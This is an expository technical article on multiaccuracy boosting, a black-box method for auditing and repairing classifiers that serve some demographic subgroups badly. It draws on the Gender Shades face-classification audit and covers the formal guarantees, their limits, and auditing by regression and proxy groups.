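# Multiaccuracy boosting: finding and repairing the subgroups a model serves badly

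## Models that fail on some groups, and what is needed to repair them

Multiaccuracy boosting is a method for correcting a finished classifier on the groups of people for whom it works badly. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as photographs of men and women, or patients with and without a disease. The method doesn't require access to the classifier's inner workings or a list of the groups it serves badly. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou proposed it in *Multiaccuracy*, a Stanford University preprint (2018), and published a conference version under the same title (2019). Their motivating case was an audit of commercial face-analysis services from earlier in 2018.

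### The Gender Shades audit

That audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial services that classify the gender of a face in a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a computer vision company based in China, sold the services. Two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so the researchers built a new one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. They used only two genders because the services offered no others.

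| Misclassified faces (%) | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of the benchmark | 100 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 |

All three services were right about nine times in ten, but IBM's accuracy was 34.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each service's mistakes.

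Poor photographs were one possible explanation, since the portraits from the European parliaments tended to have higher resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, where resolution was comparable to the European ones and skin types varied most. All the mistakes Microsoft's service made on those portraits were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause. Darker skin may be correlated with facial geometry or styles of gender presentation that were scarce in the training data, in which case "darker-skinned women" only roughly describes the people the services failed on.

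### Why a good average can hide a bad group

A model's overall error is the average of its errors in the separate groups, weighted by the size of each. If a group makes up 5% of the population and has an error of 40%, it adds 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, to the overall error. If the error for the other 95% of people is 2%, the overall error is 3.9%, and the model is about 96% accurate. Fully repairing the model for this group would raise overall accuracy only to about 98%, so a developer who watches the average has little incentive to make the repair and is unlikely to notice that it is needed.

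The overall error therefore depends heavily on the mix of people in the test set. In IJB-A, a benchmark released by the US government, darker-skinned women are 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. If IBM's error in each of the four groups were the same as in the table, its overall error on that mix would be about 5%, less than half the 12.1% that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. Kim and colleagues say the services' roughly 90% accuracy was measured on "a popular benchmark", but the figure comes from Buolamwini and Gebru's new, balanced one. The average accuracy might well have been higher on a more typical benchmark.

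Such gaps persist in more recent classifiers. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained two standard image networks to classify gender on three public face collections and reached overall accuracies between 92.3% and 98.9%. They then divided the test faces by combinations of demographic traits with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 92.3% overall to 65.9% for one combination of race, age and bad lighting. That gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the lowest score among many small groups is partly bad luck (65.9% could mean 29 correct answers out of 44). Few auditors would have listed this combination in advance, and a search limited to the usual demographic categories would have missed it.

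### The repairer's position

The person who discovers a failure of this kind often did not build the model. The Home Office was in much the same position with face-matching software it had bought, although matching faces is a different task from sorting them into two kinds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software, made by Cognitec, which British police use to search for suspects among custody photographs. When the right person was in the database, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person was not in the database, the software returned a false candidate, at one setting of the match threshold, for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. A stricter threshold eliminated the false candidates, but the software then found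 only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, and fewer of the Black subjects (87%) than of the White (91%) or Asian ones (98%). According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the ministry responded by buying a different algorithm, and the police reissued their guidance on checking matches by eye.

Kim and colleagues consider a client who wants better predictions from the model already in use. They assume black-box access, meaning the client can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see or change its weights, the numbers set by training. The client must therefore rely on post-processing, which changes the model's outputs instead of retraining it.

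The more obvious remedy is to retrain the model on a more representative set of people, which Kim and colleagues accept as an eventual goal. They give two reasons why this may not be feasible. Data from minority populations is often scarce for historical and social reasons, and there may be too little to train a complex model. Also, only a model's owner can retrain it, and the owner may have no financial or social incentive to do so. The second reason does not always hold, since Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released improved versions within months of the Gender Shades audit. But that audit had named them publicly, and an ordinary customer with a complaint can't apply the same pressure.

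Customers also learn little about the models they buy. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ did not tell users what data they had trained on, and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Microsoft and Face++ returned only the label "male" or "female", while IBM also returned a confidence score. Such a score helps a repair method that works only on the model's outputs, because it distinguishes low-confidence errors from high-confidence ones.

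Besides access to the model, the repairer needs some labelled examples, which are inputs with known right answers. Kim and colleagues ran three experiments, using samples of 855 faces, 3,017 adults from an income survey and 4,000 people from a British health database. Samples of this size contain few members of any small group. Among 855 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population has about 43 members. If the model gets 17 of them wrong, the measured error is 40%, with a standard error of 7 or 8 percentage points from random sampling. Forty-three photographs are enough to suspect a problem, but too few to train a face classifier from scratch.

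Group membership is also often unrecorded. CelebA, the set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs on which Kim and colleagues trained their gender classifier, has no race labels, so they could not use it to measure the classifier's accuracy by race. Even where such labels exist, somebody has to decide which groups to check, and the failures that Aslam and colleagues found involve combinations for which there is no ready list. Someone repairing a model may know that it makes too many mistakes without knowing whether they are concentrated in particular groups.

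### Terms

In the method's notation, x is an input, such as a photograph or a person's record, and y(x) is its true label, either 0 or 1.

- The *initial model*, f₀, is the finished classifier that needs repair. It gives each input a *score* f₀(x) between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that label 1 is more likely. The same notation without the subscript, f(x), stands for the score from any model, repaired or not.
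- *Rounding* turns a score into a decision. A score above 1/2 becomes 1 and any other score becomes 0.
- The *audit set* is the small labelled sample that the repairer uses to find and correct the model's errors.
- The *residual* is the prediction minus the true label, f(x) − y(x). It is positive where the model predicts too high and negative where it predicts too low.
- The *group mass* of a group, written γ (gamma), is the share of the population that belongs to it.
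- The *group error* is the share of a group's members whose rounded score differs from their true label.

For example, a person with label 1 and a score of 0.3 has a residual of −0.7. The score rounds to 0, so this person also counts towards the group error. With a score of 0.6, the residual would be −0.4 and the decision would be right.

"Population" means the people on whom the repairer will judge the final model, and the audit set should be a representative sample of them. They need not resemble the people in the original training data. Kim and colleagues allow the repairer to choose a population in which historically neglected groups have more weight than they have in society. They did something similar when they trained a model on CelebA and audited it on the balanced portraits from *Gender Shades*. They assume nothing about the initial model. Its developers may have trained it in good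 faith on unbalanced data, or they may have deliberately built it to fail one group while appearing accurate overall.

### Bias, error and disparity

People use "bias" to mean at least three different faults in a model, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

In multiaccuracy, a model has group bias when the average residual within a group is not zero, which means that its scores for that group are too high or too low on average. Because group bias is an average, it is a poor guide to individual decisions. Suppose that half of a group's members have label 1, and that a model gives each member a score of 0.9 or 0.1 at random, with equal probability. The average score and the average label are both 0.5, so the group bias is zero, but half of the decisions are wrong.

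A model can also have a large bias on a group but a low group error. If 90% of the group have label 1 and the model gives everyone a score of 0.6, the bias, or average residual, is −0.3. But every score rounds to 1, so the group error is only 10%. A bank would care about the bias if it used the scores to set interest rates, and about the group error if it only accepted or refused applicants at the cut-off of 1/2.

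The IBM figures give both the group error and the average residual, if the service's answers are treated as scores of 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Of every 100 darker-skinned people in the benchmark, about 46 are women and 54 are men. The service took about 16 of the women for men and 6 or 7 of the men for women. The group error is therefore about 22%, but the average residual is only about 0.1, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Among darker-skinned women alone, every mistake is in the same direction, so the average residual is 0.347, as large as the error rate of 34.7%. A check for group bias can therefore reveal more when it divides people more finely.

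Disparity is the difference between groups in their error or in some other rate, such as the share of false alarms. A model with an error of 30% in every group has no disparity but serves everybody badly. If the errors are 1% and 4%, the model serves both groups fairly well, though members of one are four times as likely to suffer a mistake. A developer can also remove a disparity by making the model worse for the group it serves best. Kim and colleagues object to fairness rules that demand equal rates because such rules limit how useful the model can be. They aim instead to lower the error wherever it is high, which is a sensible goal for gender classification, where a correct answer for one person takes nothing away from another. The goal is less adequate where people compete for a loan or a job, since they may have a claim to equal treatment as well as to accurate prediction.

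### What Kim, Ghorbani and Zou proposed

Their proposal combines a condition, multiaccuracy, with an algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost. Multiaccuracy requires, roughly, that the model have almost no group bias in any group that a simple learning procedure could identify. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had introduced the condition for models that predict probabilities, and Kim and colleagues adapted it to yes-or-no classification. The algorithm trains a simple second model on the audit set to predict the first model's residuals, adjusts the scores of the people whom the second model singles out, and repeats both steps until the second model finds no further notable pattern. Kim and colleagues proved that the algorithm stops and that it cannot greatly raise the error in the groups it checks where the initial model already did well. In their test on faces, the error for darker-skinned women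 fell from 39.8% to 12.5%, although the algorithm's only information about race or gender came from the images and the audit set's gender labels. They said the main limit of the approach is that it cannot correct mistakes whose pattern is too complicated for the second model to learn.

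## Multiaccuracy: what the condition requires

The strength of the multiaccuracy guarantee depends on which groups the repairer chooses to check for bias and how large a bias they choose to tolerate. If either choice is poor, a bad model can satisfy the condition.

### The definition

A model f is multiaccurate for a class C, with tolerance α (alpha), if every function c in C satisfies

|E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))]| ≤ α.

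- c is a *test function*, which gives each input a weight between −1 and 1. The simplest kind gives weight 1 to the members of a group and 0 to everyone else.
- C, the *class*, is the collection of test functions that the repairer wants to check.
- f(x) − y(x) is the residual.
- E stands for the average over the whole population, including the people to whom c gives weight 0. This average is the *test value* of c.
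- α is the largest test value, in either direction, that the repairer will accept.

The conference version includes the vertical bars, which remove the sign of the test value. In the 2018 preprint, Kim and colleagues required only that the test value itself be at most α. With a simple group test, this catches scores that are too high but misses scores that are too low. The preprint's version therefore works only if C also contains the negative of each test, which gives members weight −1.

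Kim had helped to introduce the condition a year earlier in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017). The paper started from "accuracy in expectation", which means that the average score in a group matches the group's true average. It required this of every group in a collection, and also proposed a stricter condition, multicalibration. According to *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026), multiaccuracy is equivalent to indistinguishability, a condition from complexity theory for which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had already published a construction in 2009.

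Suppose a computer assigns each person a random label, choosing 1 with probability f(x). Multiaccuracy means that, for every c in C, the average of c(x) times the label is nearly the same for these random labels as for the true ones. The tests in C therefore can't distinguish the two sets of labels, although other tests might.

### Why small groups get a weaker guarantee

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and the model gives its members an average score of 0.3, but half of them have label 1. The average residual in the group is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Everyone outside the group contributes nothing, so the test value is 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02. The model fails this test if α is 0.01 and passes if α is 0.05. At α = 0.05, the model could give every member a score of 0 and still pass, since 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05.

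The test value of a group is its mass γ times its average residual. Multiaccuracy therefore limits the bias inside a group to α/γ, as Blanc also notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026). With α = 0.01, the average score can be off by up to 0.02 in a group that makes up half the population and by up to 0.1 in a group that makes up a tenth. For a group of 1%, the limit is 1, which has no effect because no residual can be larger than 1.

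This weakness arises because an audit set contains few members of a small group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' definition averages within each group instead of over the whole population, so α directly limits the bias in every group. But their algorithm still needs enough data to estimate population-wide averages to within about α times γ when it checks a group of mass γ to within α.

Someone repairing a model who wants a bias of at most 0.1 in every group that makes up 5% or more of the population must therefore set α to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The audit set in the face experiment had 855 labelled faces. With that many, the standard error of the test value for a 5% group can be almost 0.008, which is larger than α.

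Increasing the group's share of the population also tightens the limit. With α = 0.01, the limit on the bias for darker-skinned women is about 0.23 in a population with the IJB-A benchmark's demographic mix and about 0.05 in one with the mix used in *Gender Shades*, where these women are almost five times as common.

### A group that passes with every answer wrong

In the extreme case, a group with no bias can have a group error of 100%. Suppose that half of a group's members have label 1, and that the model gives each of them a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. Every decision is wrong, even though the model predicts the right number of positive labels. Half of the residuals are −1 and half are +1, so their average is zero and the model passes the group's own test at any tolerance.

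IBM's mistakes on darker-skinned people partly cancel in the same way, with 0 again standing for a woman and 1 for a man. Mistakes on darker-skinned women contribute 0.213 × 0.347 = 0.074 to the group's test value, and mistakes on darker-skinned men contribute −0.250 × 0.120 = −0.030. The total is 0.044, so the service would pass the test at α = 0.05. It would fail a separate test for darker-skinned women, where the value is 0.074.

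A test function can also use negative weights to stop the mistakes from cancelling. If c is 1 for darker-skinned women, −1 for darker-skinned men and 0 for everyone else, the two contributions add up to 0.104. This test works because its weights follow the true labels within the group.

### From bias to errors: Proposition 1

Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee about wrong decisions. Their Proposition 1 uses the *label pattern* of a group S, a function that is 1 for members with label 0, −1 for members with label 1, and 0 for everyone outside the group. It is written ŷ_S(x), where ŷ(x) = 1 − 2y(x) and the subscript restricts the function to S, with zero elsewhere.

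The proposition has three assumptions. The group S has mass at least γ. The class C contains some function c that is close to the label pattern, in the sense that E[|c(x) − ŷ_S(x)|] is at most a number τ (tau). And the model f is multiaccurate for C with tolerance α. The conclusion is that

group error on S ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ.

The proof compares the test value of the label pattern with the test value of c.

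1. The label pattern may not be in C, but c is, so the test value of c is at most α. Replacing c with the label pattern changes the weights by at most τ on average, and no residual is larger than 1. The test value of the label pattern is therefore at most α + τ.
2. For a member with label 0, the label pattern is 1 and the residual is f(x), so their product is f(x). For a member with label 1, the label pattern is −1 and the residual is f(x) − 1, so their product is 1 − f(x). In both cases the product is the size of the residual, and it is never negative. Mistakes cannot cancel.
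3. If the model misclassifies a member, the score is on the wrong side of 1/2 (or exactly on it), so the residual has a size of at least 1/2. The test value of the label pattern is therefore at least 1/2 times the share of the population that is both in S and misclassified. That share is the mass of S times its group error, which is at least γ times the group error.
4. Together, these steps give (1/2) × γ × group error ≤ α + τ. Multiplying both sides by 2/γ gives the result.

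In the group where every answer is wrong, the label pattern's test value equals the group's mass. A class containing a close approximation to that pattern would therefore reveal the failure.

### How weak the guarantee is

If α and τ are both 0.01 and the group makes up 10% of the population, the bound on the group's error is 2 × 0.02/0.1 = 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing. To guarantee an error of at most 10% in the same group, α + τ must be at most 0.005, or 0.0025 for a group half as large. The bound is weak partly because step 3 allows for mistakes with scores very close to 1/2. If a model outputs only 0 or 1, every mistake has a residual of size 1 and the bound falls by half, to 20% in the first example.

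The assumption about c is also demanding, because a function that close to the label pattern is already a good classifier for the group. Predicting label 0 where c is positive and label 1 elsewhere would be wrong for at most τ/γ of the members. In the example, that is 10%, whereas the proposition guarantees an error rate of at most 40% for f. But the proposition's guarantee applies to a single model f on every group whose label pattern some function in C approximates, and nobody has to know in advance which groups those are.

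Kim and colleagues summarise the assumption as requiring that some function in C "correlates well" with the labels in the group. A moderate correlation is not enough. In a small example, the population is divided equally among four types of people, and a test c follows the label pattern of the whole population except for type IV.

| Type | True label | Score f(x) | Residual | Test c(x) | c(x) × residual |
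|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column and the residuals both average zero, so the model passes the tests for c and for the whole population with a tolerance of zero. Used as a classifier, c would be right about types I, II and III, or 75% of people, while the model is right about only half. The model's scores are useless for predicting the label, because half of the people with each score, 0 or 1, have label 1.

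Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that this is a general problem. They constructed a class containing a yes-or-no test that is right 75% of the time, and a model that is perfectly multiaccurate for that class but whose scores carry no information about the labels. The test's correlation with the labels is 1/2, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect match. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, similar failures exist for almost any reasonable class.

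If C contains a test whose correlation ρ (rho) with the labels is above 1/2, multiaccuracy guarantees that a perfectly multiaccurate model has a correlation of at least 2ρ − 1. For example, a test that is right 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8, so the model's correlation is at least 0.6. Labels drawn at random from the model's scores are then right at least 80% of the time.

Proposition 1 stops being informative at the same point. For a test that is wrong on 25% of the whole population, τ is 0.5 and the error bound is 100%. The result of Casacuberta and colleagues implies that no sharper proof could lower this bound below 50%. They also showed that the problem disappears if the model must be both multiaccurate and calibrated, a condition called calibrated multiaccuracy.

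### Which groups to check

Richer classes give stronger guarantees, but no small sample contains enough information to produce a model that is multiaccurate over every possible function. If C contained every function, it would include the label pattern of the whole population. The average size of a multiaccurate model's residuals would then be at most α, so the model would have to be almost right about almost everyone.

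Real failures would also be impossible to separate from chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then presents a group that did better than the model predicted. The model may have been wrong about these people, or they may have been lucky. An auditor who may choose any group can always find one by listing the people who did better than predicted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore protect only *computationally identifiable* groups, meaning those that a limited kind of computation can pick out from the data. An arbitrary list of people doesn't qualify, since the only way to describe it is to write it out.

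Kim and colleagues' sample-size formula shows how much this restriction helps. For a finite class, the number of examples needed to check every test at once grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by α². With 60 yes-or-no features, there are 120 groups defined by one feature and about 7.8 million defined by a combination of four. The logarithm rises only from 4.8 to 15.9, so the repairer can check 65,000 times as many groups with a little more than three times the data. If C contained every subset of a population of N people, the logarithm would be about 0.7 × N, and the sample would have to be about as large as the population.

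Three kinds of class are small enough to be practical:

- *Conjunctions* are groups defined by several conditions that must all be true, such as "female, over 60, a smoker and self-employed". The preprint uses conjunctions of four conditions as its example.
- *Shallow decision trees* ask a short series of yes-or-no questions, where each question can depend on the previous answer. The conference version uses trees with four levels of questions. Such a tree divides people into as many as 16 groups and can give each a different weight, including a negative one, so it can express label patterns as well as single groups.
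- *Linear functions* multiply each feature by a number and add up the results. They give people graded weights instead of sorting them into members and non-members.

Groups in a class can overlap, and one person may belong to thousands of them. Combinations of groups need to be checked because errors can cancel in the larger groups. Suppose a population is split equally among young women, old women, young men and old men, and the model's average residual is 0.2 for young women and old men and −0.2 for old women and young men. The average is then zero for women, men, the young and the old. A test for old women alone has a value of −0.05, which the model fails if α is 0.01. Unlike conditions that require equal error rates, multiaccuracy does not compare groups with one another.

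The groups need not involve race, gender or any other protected trait, and the data need not record such traits if other features reveal them. But no class can make up for missing features. If a lender knew nothing about a community's members except their membership, no test could tell which of them would repay a loan.

The repairer must also choose tests that the initial model does not already pass. *Logistic regression* is a standard method that multiplies features by weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) proves that a common form of it, which adds a penalty of α times the total size of the weights, produces a model that is multiaccurate for its own features. At the best weights, a small change to any one weight cannot reduce the sum of the prediction loss and the penalty. Such a change alters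 the loss at a rate equal to that feature's test value and the penalty at a rate of α, so the test value cannot be larger than α. Checking the model with the same features on the same population would therefore find nothing to repair. Linear tests are more useful when the features or the population are new, or when the initial model is of a different kind.

### One fixed label for each input

Kim and colleagues treat the true label as a function y(x), so each input has one right answer. This is reasonable for photographs in a gender classification benchmark, where copies of a photograph would have the same label, but less so for predictions about income, disease or loans, where two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead assume that each person has some probability of a positive outcome, and that the actual outcome is drawn at random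 with that probability.

The definition of multiaccuracy works in both settings, provided that the average covers the randomness in the labels as well as the choice of person, but the failures look different. If every member of a group has a 50% chance of label 1, a model can be wrong about all of them only by chance. But it could give half of the members a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0 and still pass the group's test. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this example to show that the condition is too weak to rule out discrimination, because the model gives opposite scores to people with the same chance of label 1.

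Random labels weaken Proposition 1 more, because no function of x can closely match a label pattern that depends partly on chance. Suppose each member of a group has a 10% chance of label 1, whatever the person's record contains. The best possible rule predicts label 0 for everyone and is wrong for 10% of the group. The closest test function gives every member a weight of 1 and differs from the label pattern by 2 for a tenth of them, so τ is 0.2 × γ. Even with α = 0, the proposition guarantees only that the group error is at most 40%. If the chance of label 1 is 25%, the bound rises to 100%.

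## Auditing: finding groups by predicting the model's errors

A repairer could check a class of 7.8 million groups by computing every test value. Kim and colleagues replace this search with a learning algorithm, the *auditor*. The auditor receives the audit set with each person's residual in place of the true label and returns a function h that predicts the residual from the person's features. If h predicts well, the model's errors follow a pattern that h describes.

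### From a search to a regression

The function h is a test function like any c in the class, except that the auditor chooses it after seeing the errors. The model passes the audit if E[h(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] is at most α. This condition doesn't need an absolute value because the auditor also chooses the sign of h.

Ordinary regression can do this job. Write r for the residual. The squared error of h as a prediction of r is

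E[(h − r)²] = E[r²] − 2E[h · r] + E[h²].

Predicting 0 for everyone has a squared error of E[r²]. If h has a smaller error, 2E[h · r] must be larger than E[h²], so h has a positive test value. Conversely, suppose some c in the class has a test value of v. Then the function v · c has a squared error of at most E[r²] − v², so whenever there is a violation, a regression that may rescale the functions in the class can achieve a smaller error than predicting 0.

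The scale of h matters when the repairer compares its test value with α. Suppose a model scores a group 0.2 too low, the group makes up 10% of the population, and everyone else's scores are right on average. A test that gives members weight 1 and others weight 0 has an absolute value of 0.02, so the model fails at α = 0.01. A perfect regression would return h = −0.2 for members and 0 for others, giving a test value of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, so the model would pass. The repairer should therefore rescale h so that its largest absolute weight is 1 before applying the threshold.

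The repairer should estimate the test value on examples that the auditor did not use to fit h, because h matches the residuals on its fitting examples partly by chance.

### Ridge regression and regression trees

Kim and colleagues used two auditors. For faces, they used *ridge regression*, which fits a linear function of the features and adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to keep the function from fitting individual examples too closely. As with any linear test, everyone belongs to the resulting "group" to some degree. If one feature measured skin tone and another hair length, h could rise with each, but it could not single out people with both dark skin and long hair unless another feature recorded the combination.

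According to the preprint, the face auditor was trained to predict 1/(1 − f(x) − y(x)), with some smoothing for extreme values, instead of the plain residual. This target is the rate at which the prediction loss changes with the score. For a person with label 1, it is about −1.1 at a score of 0.9 and −10 at a score of 0.1, while the residuals are −0.1 and −0.9. The target emphasizes confident mistakes, but its magnitude is at least 1 even when the model is right, and its sign always follows the true label. The auditor therefore learns something about who is a man or a woman as well as where the model errs.

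For the income and health data, Kim and colleagues fitted the plain residual with a *regression tree* of depth 5. The tree sorts people by their answers to up to five questions into at most 32 groups, called "leaves", and h(x) is the average residual of the audit examples in the same leaf as x. The income audit set has 3,017 people, so a tree with all 32 leaves has an average of 94 people per leaf.

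Trees can express combinations that linear functions cannot. In the earlier example where errors cancelled between young and old and between women and men, a linear function of age and sex finds nothing, while a tree with two questions describes the pattern exactly. The usual fitting method may not find that tree, because it picks one question at a time by how much each reduces the squared error, and neither age nor sex reduces it alone. With only these two features, the method would still find the pattern at the second question. With fifty other features, it might use all five questions on those. An auditor's protection therefore depends on what its learning algorithm can find, which may be less than what its class can express.

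### Why some groups are too hard to find

Learning theory calls the auditor's task *weak agnostic learning*. A weak agnostic learner for a class C of functions receives examples with labels between −1 and 1. If the average product of some c in C and the labels is above α, the learner must return a function h whose average product with the labels is above β, a smaller positive number. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any function in C closely, and "weak" means that h may be much worse than the best c. The function h does not have to belong to C, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out.

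A weak agnostic learner acts as an auditor when it is given the residuals as labels. Whenever a test in C exceeds the tolerance, the learner returns an h that the repairer can use for a correction. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) contains a version for models that sort inputs into k categories, which runs the learner separately on the residuals of each category.

The reverse also holds. Suppose someone who wants to learn to predict yes-or-no labels has an auditor that works for every model.

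1. Take the model that gives everyone a score of 1/2.
2. Its residual is 1/2 − y(x), which is 1/2 for people with label 0 and −1/2 for people with label 1. This is half of the label pattern from Proposition 1.
3. If some c in C has an average product with the label pattern above 2α, its test value is above α, so the auditor must return an h with a positive test value.
4. That h is correlated with the labels, which is what a weak learner has to deliver.

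Auditing a class is therefore as hard as weakly learning it, and computer scientists believe that weak agnostic learning is very hard for many classes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that the worst-case time for the related problem of multicalibration grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so an audit set can contain enough information to identify a badly served group that nobody can find in a reasonable time.

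Casacuberta and colleagues constructed a class with such groups. Each function in the class has a secret key. In one case, the function's values on 80% of the population encode the key so redundantly that it can be recovered even from a badly corrupted copy of them. On the other 20%, the values come from a pseudorandom function, which anyone with the key can compute but which looks random to everyone else. Suppose the true labels follow one of these functions on the 20% and are random elsewhere, and a model gives everyone a score of 1/2. The right test then has an absolute value of 0.1, but no efficient auditor can find it, even if it can request labels for inputs it chooses. It is also impossible for an efficient algorithm to produce a model whose test values for this class are all clearly below 0.1.

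The same paper also qualifies the link between learning and multiaccuracy. A finished multicalibrated model can be used to predict the labels about as well as the best function in the class, but a multiaccurate one may not help with this, as the test that was right 75% of the time showed. The hardness argument above applies to the search for violations, and a model can be multiaccurate without anyone having done a hard search.

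These constructions are artificial, and a model that fails because it had too few training examples is unlikely to fail in a cryptographic pattern. Kim and colleagues conclude from their experiments that real mistakes are often simple enough to find. They also want to guard against malicious developers, and the hard cases matter more there because such a developer could in principle use a cryptographic key to hide a failure.

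Kim and colleagues point out that the linear class is efficient to audit when it uses graded weights, because linear regression finds the best-fitting function directly. But the yes-or-no version, where people belong to a group if a weighted sum of their features exceeds a threshold, has no known efficient auditor that works for all data.

### Finding a group without its label

None of these auditors needs a column for race or gender. If the features can identify a set of people who mostly belong to a badly served group, the average residual in that set will differ from zero, and a regression can detect the difference. Such a set is a *proxy* for the group.

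A correction that uses a proxy reaches some of the wrong people. Take the earlier group, which makes up 10% of the population and is scored 0.2 too low by the model. Suppose the auditor can pick out only a proxy set of the same size, and 80% of the people in it belong to the group. The average residual in the set is 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16, so the correction raises everyone's score in it by 0.16.

| People | Share of population | Average residual before | Average residual after |
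|---|---|---|---|
| Members inside the proxy set | 8% | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Members outside it | 2% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Non-members inside it | 2% | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Everyone else | 88% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy set now has no bias, and the bias of the whole group has shrunk from −0.2 to −0.072. But a fifth of the members got no help, and the non-members inside the set now have scores that are too high. Any of these non-members with a true label of 0 and an old score between 0.34 and 0.5 now gets a wrong decision. A later round of auditing can fix this only if some feature separates members from non-members. An auditor can therefore reduce a group's average bias without having a label for the group, but the help is more uneven when the proxy is less precise.

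In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) proved that the test value of the true group is at most the test value of the proxy plus the proxy's error, which is the share of the population it misclassifies. This holds because the two test values can differ only through the misclassified people, and no residual is larger than 1. A second limit, which is tighter if the model is accurate, replaces the proxy's error with the square root of the product of that error and the model's mean squared error.

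In the example, the proxy misplaces 4% of the population, so after the correction the group's test value is at most 0.04. The actual value is 0.0072. For a group of this size, the limit allows an average residual of up to 0.4, twice the group's initial bias.

Using the limit requires knowing the proxy's error, which takes a second data set with group labels but not necessarily outcomes. Bharti and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 census records from California. They removed race from the data, trained proxies on the remaining features, and predicted whether working adults earned more than $50,000. The proxy for white women misclassified 12.2% of people, the proxy for Asian people 6.0%, and the proxy for Black women 2.7%. But Black women are only about 3% of California's population, so a proxy that never marked anyone as a member would have a similar error, and the limit would then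 allow almost any bias inside the group.

Some proxies were surprisingly accurate given that the group's column was missing. In a second census task, with sex removed, the proxy for women had an error of 7.9%, helped by a question about having given birth in the past year. In a third experiment, on 127,118 chest X-rays, a proxy that used only image features was wrong about sex in 2.7% of cases and about whether the patient was white in 9.2%.

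The main results concern multicalibration, which is stricter than multiaccuracy, so the limits also apply to multiaccuracy. Correcting a decision tree on the proxy groups lowered the guaranteed limit on the worst violation for the true groups from 0.21 to 0.13 on income, from 0.25 to 0.09 on public health insurance and from 0.42 to 0.13 on X-rays. Two better X-ray models started with limits of 0.11 and 0.12. Their violations on the proxy groups were already only about 0.03, so further correction hardly helped. Most of the remaining limit came from the proxies' errors, which no change to the model can reduce.

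### What the auditor sees

An auditor can only use the information its input preserves. For faces, Kim and colleagues gave the auditor a short list of numbers for each image instead of raw pixels. The numbers came from a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns without labels to compress an image into numbers from which it can rebuild the picture. Since the network must rebuild the whole face from them, the numbers should retain traits such as skin tone.

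An alternative to the autoencoder is to take the numbers from the classifier's own inner layers, which requires more than black-box access. Kim and colleagues repeated the repair with the last and second-to-last layers. On the portraits from *Gender Shades*, the error rate for darker-skinned women after the repair was 12.5% with the autoencoder, 13.6% with the last layer and 17.0% with the second-to-last. The test set had about 88 such women, so these rates correspond to 11, 12 and 15 mistakes, and using the autoencoder instead of the last layer avoided only one mistake.

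LFW+a, a larger set of photographs with 6,880 test faces, gives firmer evidence. The error rate for women was 11.3% with the autoencoder, 13.6% with the last layer and 12.6% with the second-to-last layer. For men, the rates were 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.4%, respectively. Men are 79% of the set, so by these rates the second-to-last layer should have the lowest overall error, although the published overall error is lowest for the autoencoder.

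Kim and colleagues suggest that a network trained to recognise gender on unbalanced data discards information about skin colour, and they take the comparison as support for giving trustworthy classifiers access to sensitive information. The differences are too small and mixed to establish that, but the comparison does suggest that the repair can work with several representations.

### Reading h as a diagnosis

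The size of h(x) can also help a developer see where a model goes wrong. Kim and colleagues note that collecting more training data may not improve the model if the developer doesn't know whose data to collect. They ranked the test portraits by the size of h(x) and looked at both ends of the ranking.

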